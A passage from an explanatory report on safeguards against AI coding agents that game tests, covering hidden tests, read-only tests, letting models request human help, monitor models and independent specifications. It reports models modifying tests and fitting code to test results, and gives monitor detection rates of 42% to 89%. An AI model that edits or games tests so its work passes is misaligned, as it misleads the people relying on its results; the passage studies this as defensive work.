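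Hiding the tests from the model lowered the rate of violations in ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but also lowered success on ordinary tasks. When the description is vague, a model that cannot see the tests has less information about what the code should do. In *AgentSWE*, the average score for an agent that translates scientific PDFs was 0 with no visible cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. A developer can therefore show the model a few examples and hide the rest. The hidden tests must stay out of the repair loop, because a model that keeps receiving their results can gradually fit its code to them.

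Making the tests read-only is a compromise. Zhong and colleagues found that it restored performance on ordinary tasks while preventing changes to the tests. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly exploited the tests by changing them, but it did not stop other kinds of exploitation. It also gets in the way of legitimate work, because when a user asks for a change in how a program behaves, some old tests may need to change too, and a person then has to approve each edit.

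The same researchers also let the model end a task by asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate of violations fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Success on ordinary tasks fell slightly, and a person has to answer the requests. Having another model look for violations afterwards was less dependable. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

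Of the four safeguards in the table, only a separately written specification addresses the misreading behind Query 2. Its author should work from the user's request without first seeing the model's code or tests. A second model is an inexpensive choice of author, but it may misread the question in the same way. A person who knows the business is a better choice, although their time is usually the most expensive part of the check. For a small query, one worked example may be enough. The shop's owner could say that two March orders from customer A and one from customer B should give an answer of 2, and Query 2 would fail that test.
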